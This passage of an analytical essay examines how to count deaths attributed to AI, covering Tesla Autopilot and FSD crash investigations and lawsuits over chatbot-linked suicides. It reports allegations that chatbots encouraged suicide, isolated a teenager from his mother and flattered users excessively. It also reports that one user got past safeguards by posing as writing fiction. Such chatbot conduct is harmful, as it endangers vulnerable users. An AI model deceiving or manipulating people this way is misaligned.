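Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023 and sent the cars a software update with stronger warnings. By January 2026, it had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024 to check whether the update was adequate. By May, the agency knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

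NHTSA has since opened investigations into FSD, which can also turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights but still needs an attentive driver. One investigation concerns fog, glare and other conditions that impair the car's cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes and one death. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system warned the driver too late or not at all, and in several it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. These failures are closer to an AI malfunction than what NHTSA found with Autopilot.

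In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall, and added six more potentially related incidents to it (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes another investigation, opened in October 2025, into traffic violations such as running red lights. It covers about 2.9 million cars.

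### What a crash report can show

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report fatal and other serious crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They must therefore report a crash even if the driver switched the system off 20 seconds earlier. A report shows that a system was in use shortly before the crash, but not that it caused the crash.

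On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The car was reportedly using driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), and the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB then found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Anyone who had counted the death as an FSD death in June would have had to reconsider it in July.

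The Associated Press also reported that over a decade NHTSA had opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's systems, more than a dozen of them fatal. The Katy crash is one of the 46, so that total does not measure deaths the software caused either. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further filings. Redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to tell whether any of those crashes resemble the one in Katy.

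Reports can also miss crashes. Tesla learns of most crashes automatically only if an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends the data, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey. Police almost always know about a death but may not know that Autopilot was on.

Unofficial totals are much higher than NHTSA's 14. In October 2024, Wikipedia's list of Autopilot crashes included 51 reported deaths, 44 of them marked as verified. The list covers other countries and a longer period, and includes deaths in which Autopilot's involvement is established but its causal role is not. The three figures therefore cover different sets of deaths, so averaging them would not give a meaningful estimate.

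### Whether a death can count as a fraction

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old standing beside the SUV, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

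In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay its share, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public (2025). A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting the company.

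The NTSB's finding of an override in Katy suggested that the software was not to blame. Tesla argued that McGee had also overridden Autopilot, by keeping his foot on the accelerator, but the Florida jury still gave Tesla a third of the responsibility. An override therefore doesn't necessarily clear the maker of responsibility if its design or marketing encouraged the driver to stop paying attention.

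The death counts under a contributing-factor test but not under a primary-cause test. In a brief opposing the punitive damages, the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, said the jury had found the driver "primarily responsible" (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

A fractional rule would count 0.33 of a death, so it would take 304 similar deaths to reach a total of 100. An advantage of this rule is that a small change in a jury's view changes the count only slightly, whereas under a primary-cause test a shift from 49% to 51% can add a whole death.

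But a jury's percentages divide legal responsibility. They don't measure how likely Benavides was to survive without Autopilot. She might have lived if either McGee had watched the road or Tesla's system had stopped the car. If so, each failure would be a but-for cause of the whole death, even though the shares of fault must add up to 100%. Many lawsuits also settle before a jury assigns percentages, so most deaths would have no fraction to add.

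Fractions work better for statistical estimates. Suppose a study finds that a third of 300 deaths would not have happened without a particular system, but cannot identify which ones. Counting 100 deaths is then reasonable, because it estimates how many whole deaths the system caused. Adding up 300 jury findings that the system was 33% at fault would also give about 100, but that total would measure the system's share of the blame.

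### When separate crashes form one incident

Someone who accepts all 14 of NHTSA's Autopilot deaths still has to decide whether they belong to one incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the AI Incident Database's category for repeated failures, called variants. A variant shares a known incident's causes and AI systems and produces similar harm. The database's editors needed the category because they could not investigate thousands of near-identical events one by one. The definition is useful for deciding which deaths to link, but the editors did not design it to produce death tolls.

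EU financial regulation goes further by requiring banks and other financial firms to group computer failures that share a root cause, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Under the detailed rules, such failures can together count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, even if each is minor. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with California's SB 53, which has no provision for adding incidents together.

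The table shows the results of applying several possible rules to the 14 Autopilot deaths and the two 737 MAX crashes, assuming that all the deaths pass the causal test in a given question and that MCAS counts as AI.

| What links the deaths | Tesla Autopilot | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each crash is separate | 2 at most | 189 and 157 |
| Same product | 14, or at least 15 if the FSD test version is the same product | 346 |
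| Same defect | 14, if weak checks on driver attention are the defect | 346 |
| Same defect within six months | Fewer than 14 | 346, as the crashes were 132 days apart |
| Same investigation | 14 | 189 and 157 in the national accident inquiries; 346 in the US congressional inquiry |

The Tesla deaths are far below 100 under every rule. The choice of rule matters for the 737 MAX only at higher thresholds. At 200 deaths, it would qualify only if its two crashes were counted together.

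A same-product rule is too broad, because it would combine a death from a failed camera with one from a battery fire. Under a same-investigation rule, a regulator could change the toll by opening one file instead of two. The same-defect rule is the best of these, but anyone using it has to say how specific the defect must be. The two 737 MAX crashes share a defect if it is defined as the software's reliance on one sensor, but perhaps not if it is defined as the sensor fault, because investigators disagreed about why the sensor failed in the Ethiopian crash.

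The time window should suit the kind of harm. Six months is reasonable for computer failures at a bank, but it would split the Autopilot deaths, which are spread over several years, into separate incidents. A better limit for road deaths is the date a repair demonstrably removes the defect. The 20 crashes in updated Teslas would then belong to the old incident if the update failed to fix the problem, and to a new one if it worked and something else went wrong.

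### Gross and net counts

A gross count is the number of deaths attributed to a system, without subtracting the lives it saves. A net count is the number of deaths with the system in use minus the number expected without it.

Suppose a driverless fleet covers 20 billion miles in a year. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and the fleet has 0.6. If investigators attribute all the fleet's deaths to its software, the counts are:

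Gross count: 20 billion × 0.6 ÷ 100 million = 120 deaths.

Deaths expected with human drivers: 20 billion × 1.2 ÷ 100 million = 240.

Net count: 120 − 240 = −120 deaths.

The fleet passes a threshold of 100 deaths in the same year that it saves a net 120 lives. If investigators blame other road users for 30 of the deaths, the gross count falls to 90, below the threshold. The net count stays at −120 because it depends on how many people die, not on who is at fault.

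A net count also depends heavily on which human driving the fleet is compared with. If the fleet drives only new cars on slow city streets in good weather, human drivers in the same conditions might have 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The expected toll would then be 100 deaths, and the net count would be 20 additional deaths.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides some of the best real-world evidence for this comparison. By the end of September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculated that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

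There is much less evidence on deaths alone. At the US average rate, 127 million miles of human driving would have involved about 1.5 deaths. At least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo by then. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck him. Neither death appears to be the software's fault. Consistent with this, the creator of Manifold's 1,000-death market remarked in December 2025 that nobody had "been killed by a Waymo yet".

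Even a record with no deaths would have proved little. If deaths occur at random at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). Human drivers would have about a 22% chance of covering 127 million miles without a death, and that chance falls below 5% only after about 250 million miles.

The injury figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer where they operate, but they don't show how much the cars reduce deaths. Most of the miles were on city streets in places with mild winters, and few were at freeway speeds, where crashes are more often lethal. The driving record also can't rule out the possibility that a software update will introduce a rare fault into every car at once.

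The net count matters more for a government deciding whether to allow driverless cars. A regulator who looked only at the gross count might ban the fleet in the example and cause 120 more deaths a year. The gross count is more useful for courts, and for forecasters who want to know whether AI will cause a disaster. It covers deaths that investigators can examine one by one, and the lives a system saves do not excuse its maker for a preventable fault.

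A net count can also hide a disaster. Suppose a faulty update to the example fleet killed another 60 people in a week. The year's net count would still be minus 60, while a gross count of deaths from that defect would be 60.

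## Suicides linked to chatbots: from court claims to a count

No agency investigates suicides the way the NTSB investigates crashes. Most of what the public knows about a chatbot's part in a suicide comes from lawsuits, in which relatives quote the conversations and the company responds to their claims. Two early suits, over the deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, contain the arguments used in most later suits.

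### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented or famous characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had invested heavily in it, in October 2024. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* lists her claims as wrongful death, product liability, negligence and unfair business practices.

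Garcia argued that the design was defective because the characters seemed human and kept her son, a child, talking without adequate safeguards while he withdrew from the people around him. She also argued that the company had failed to warn families of the danger. She alleged that the character had encouraged his suicide by asking him to "come home" after he had spoken of killing himself.

The developers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 the judge refused and was "not prepared" to accept the free-speech argument at that stage. The ruling did not address whether the chatbot caused the death, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim.

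In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. The court filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms (Fortune, 2026). Tech Justice Law, a litigation group that worked on the case, still listed it as active in a February update.

A settlement ends a dispute without anyone deciding who was right. A company may pay because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and put a dead child's messages in the news. The family may accept because an appeal could take years. Setzer's death therefore remains AI-implicated, and the settlement is very weak evidence about whether the death passes any causal test.

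### Raine v. OpenAI

Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and was soon telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025.

In their design claim, the parents say OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide before it released GPT-4o, and gave the model a human-like manner that made users dependent on it. They say the company's monitoring system repeatedly flagged their son's messages and nobody acted. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint says OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm. The parents also claim that OpenAI failed to warn users, and that ChatGPT discouraged their son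 from confiding in his mother and helped him plan his death.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. Its replies bear on different causal tests:

- Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and found information about suicide elsewhere. This is an argument about the but-for test. It makes it more likely that he would have died anyway, but does not settle the matter, since most people with such a history never die by suicide.
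- ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. This is evidence that the safeguards worked some of the time, whereas the parents' case is about the other times.
- He got around the safeguards by pretending to write about a character, and broke the terms of use. This "misuse" argument matters most under a primary-cause test. It is weaker if OpenAI could have foreseen the trick, much as NHTSA held that Tesla could have foreseen inattentive drivers.

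In February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put the Raine case and 11 other suits against OpenAI under one judge. OpenAI supported coordination and Raine's parents opposed it. The order paused the cases until the coordinating judge took over. By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No jury has yet heard the Raine case.

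### The suits of 2026

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. State attorneys general filed eight, individuals filed four, and the other was a proposed class action about children's data.

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three of the individual suits, one of which concerns a death. Mathias Habib, 15, died in April 2026 after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The group says he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are recovering from what they describe as psychosis brought on by the chatbot.

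Unlike Raine, Habib had no earlier history, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that he would have died anyway. But when police find no other cause, that does not show that the chatbot was the cause, because relatives and investigators cannot always find an explanation for a suicide.

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. Florida sued on similar grounds in June. The complaints cite suicides, violence and dangerous medical advice as examples of harm. A state can generally win a deceptive marketing claim without proving that the product killed anyone, so all nine states could win without establishing that AI caused a death.

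Other suits concern deaths that are not suicides, and their causal theories differ:

- **Medical advice.** A 31-year-old woman with epilepsy died in Seattle in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule by which she reduced the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The but-for test is easier to apply here than to a suicide, because doctors know roughly how much the drugs reduce the risk of a fatal seizure. The court would still have to decide whether she would have stopped taking them without the chatbot.
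- **Drug use.** The mother of a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 is suing over the advice ChatGPT gave him.
- **Violence.** The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.
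- **Failure to report.** Families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026, have brought seven suits. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says OpenAI knew about the danger eight months earlier. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account but did not tell the police, so the alleged cause is largely a decision by the company's staff and not something the chatbot wrote.

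### Alleged, established and reported deaths

At least 12 suicides were the subject of US lawsuits by the end of October 2026. Nine involve ChatGPT. Five of those people were in the first group of coordinated cases: Raine, Amaurie Lacey, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. The others are:

- Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025;
- Austin Gordon, 40, whose story Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, reported;
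- a 24-year-old Canadian, the subject of The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026);
- Habib.

Two more, Setzer and a 13-year-old girl from Colorado, had used Character.AI. Jonathan Gavalas, 36, had used Google's Gemini. The total has risen quickly. Frances and Pierre (2026) put it at seven suicides in at least ten suits by the end of 2025.

| Class of death | Number | Date |
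|---|---|---|
| Suicides alleged in US suits | At least 12 | End of October 2026 |
| Other deaths alleged in US suits | At least 4, plus victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting | End of October 2026 |
| Deaths for which a court or coroner has found a chatbot partly responsible | None publicly known among the deaths above | Early December 2026 |
| Deaths reported in the press and listed by LLMDeathCount | 23 | February 2026 |

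These rows overlap, so adding them together would count some cases twice. The evidence for the last row is also weak, because LLMDeathCount is a memorial website and its total comes from a news item on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the 23 deaths are suicides, but the oldest person listed, aged 83, is presumably Soelberg's mother, whom he killed.

The count in the table is zero partly because of how officials record deaths. An American coroner normally certifies the physical cause of a death and whether it was a suicide, but not what led the person to it. Coroners elsewhere sometimes record that too. In 2022 a London coroner found that online content had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm on social media. A similar finding about a chatbot would meet a contributing-factor test,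 but not a primary-cause test.

### Why the lists count too many and too few

Counting lawsuits overstates the number of deaths. Soelberg's estate and his mother's estate filed separate suits over the same murder-suicide (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). At least three of the 12 coordinated suits are about people who are alive. Matching records by personal details can also count one person twice. For example, the plaintiffs' memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another.

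Counting database entries can also treat separate cases as one. OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* (2025) combines reports about Raine with reports about Soelberg, although the cases had only the product in common. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) is a single entry for young people who used several companies' chatbots.

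Even a list that counted each person once would include some people who would have died anyway. It would also miss people whose relatives never saw the conversations. The parents of one 29-year-old American woman found her conversations five months after she died. Other families may find the messages and tell nobody, or live in countries where suing an American company is impractical. Both errors could be large, and no one knows which is larger.

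### How many users would die anyway

OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. The World Health Organization estimates the global suicide rate at about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone and its users were typical of the world's population, the expected number of suicides among them would be:

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year.

That is about 1,400 a week. With a billion users, it would be 90,000 a year. Many people will therefore have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, and use alone is not evidence of what caused their deaths.

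If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause 720 more deaths a year, 60 times the number of suicides in the lawsuits, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent the same number. Case files couldn't separate the 720 additional deaths from the 72,000 that would have happened anyway, because some of those 72,000 people would also leave long and disturbing conversations. Prevented deaths leave no case files. Lawsuits can therefore contribute to a gross count but can't show whether ChatGPT causes more suicides than it prevents.

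The plaintiffs' memorandum gives 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. At the US rate of about 14 per 100,000, roughly 9,500 of them would die by suicide in a year. A 1% change in that number would be 95 deaths, which would be hard to detect in the national total of nearly 50,000 suicides a year because chance alone would move that total by about 220 in either direction.

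OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure measures how often people in danger talk to ChatGPT, though people often mistake it for a measure of harm. It doesn't show whether they were in danger because of ChatGPT, or whether the conversation made things better or worse.

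The share isn't obviously higher than one would expect, either. If the same people appeared in the figure every week, it would amount to 0.15% of users over a year. If they were different people each week, it would amount to:

0.15% × 52 = 7.8%.

In surveys, between 1% and 2% of American adults report making a suicide plan in the past year, which is within that range. The 1.2 million still matter, because a small effect on people already at high risk could change many lives. If one in 1,000 of a single week's group died within the following year, 1,200 deaths would have been preceded by conversations like those in the lawsuits, even if ChatGPT had affected none of them.

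### What studies can show about the effect

No published trial has measured whether general-purpose chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, and the arithmetic explains why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two yearly death rates, *r*₁ and *r*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group in a trial needs about this many people:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

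To detect a 1% change from a rate of 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need to follow about 1.75 billion people in each group for a year. Even if chatbots doubled the risk, each group would need about 260,000 people. Trials of high-risk patients could be smaller, but researchers could hardly assign suicidal people to use a product suspected of harming them.

Researchers have measured milder outcomes instead. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with mental health problems either used it or joined a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell more among those who used it. This is good evidence that a carefully supervised chatbot can help, but it provides little evidence about products designed for general conversation.

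Another 2025 trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse.

The closest evidence on suicide itself comes from a survey, published in 2024, of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Of these students, 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. Together with the court files, it makes it plausible that chatbots protect some users and harm others. Neither source gives a rate, so it is unknown whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall.

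### Whether 100 suicides would be one incident

Suppose courts eventually accepted that ChatGPT was a cause of 100 suicides, as in Eterevsky's chatbot example. Under a linked-chain rule, whether they counted as one incident would depend on what the deaths had in common.

The plaintiffs have already made much of the case for treating these suits as one incident. In their memorandum, they argue that the first eight suits involve the same defendants and the same version of the same product, GPT-4o, with harm beginning in or after April 2025. They also list the same design choices in every case, including a memory that stored intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy and a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt. If one model with one set of flaws reached millions of people at once, a hundred deaths look less like coincidence than like deaths in different towns from one contaminated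 batch of medicine.

But the memorandum argued for having the cases share a judge, which requires much less than showing a common cause. It relied on a precedent in which a California appeals court approved coordination for about 600 breast implant suits, even though the implants differed in maker and design. Coordinated cases can also go to separate trials.

"The same version" is also imprecise, because OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly while people were using it. In late April 2025, about two weeks after Raine died, it withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so Habib's last conversations were probably with a later model.

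The argument for treating these deaths as separate tragedies is that each had its own history. Raine had been suicidal for years, Habib reportedly had never been suicidal, and Soelberg had paranoid delusions about his mother. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause the suit brought by Soelberg's estate while the state cases proceeded. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that failure to warn depends on which specific risks a company knew about, and that those may differ between self-harm and harm to others. His ruling was about court procedure, but the reasoning also applies to a count, because a company could have known of one danger and not the other.

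These differences do not rule out a shared defect. The two 737 MAX crashes involved the same fault, although the passengers had nothing in common and the crews responded differently. The relevant question is whether the same fault in the system contributed to each death. One plausible candidate is a weakness that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it may recommend a crisis line at first and later stop doing so.

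That is specific enough to check against the conversations. Suppose the safeguards wore down in 45 of the 100 cases, the user evaded them with a fictional story in 30, and the model never detected the danger in the other 25. A same-defect rule would give three incidents of 45, 30 and 25 deaths, all below 100. Defining the defect as "failure to protect a suicidal user" would give one incident of 100, but that definition describes the outcome rather than the fault. It would also link deaths involving ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, even though different companies built these chatbots and no single repair could fix them all.
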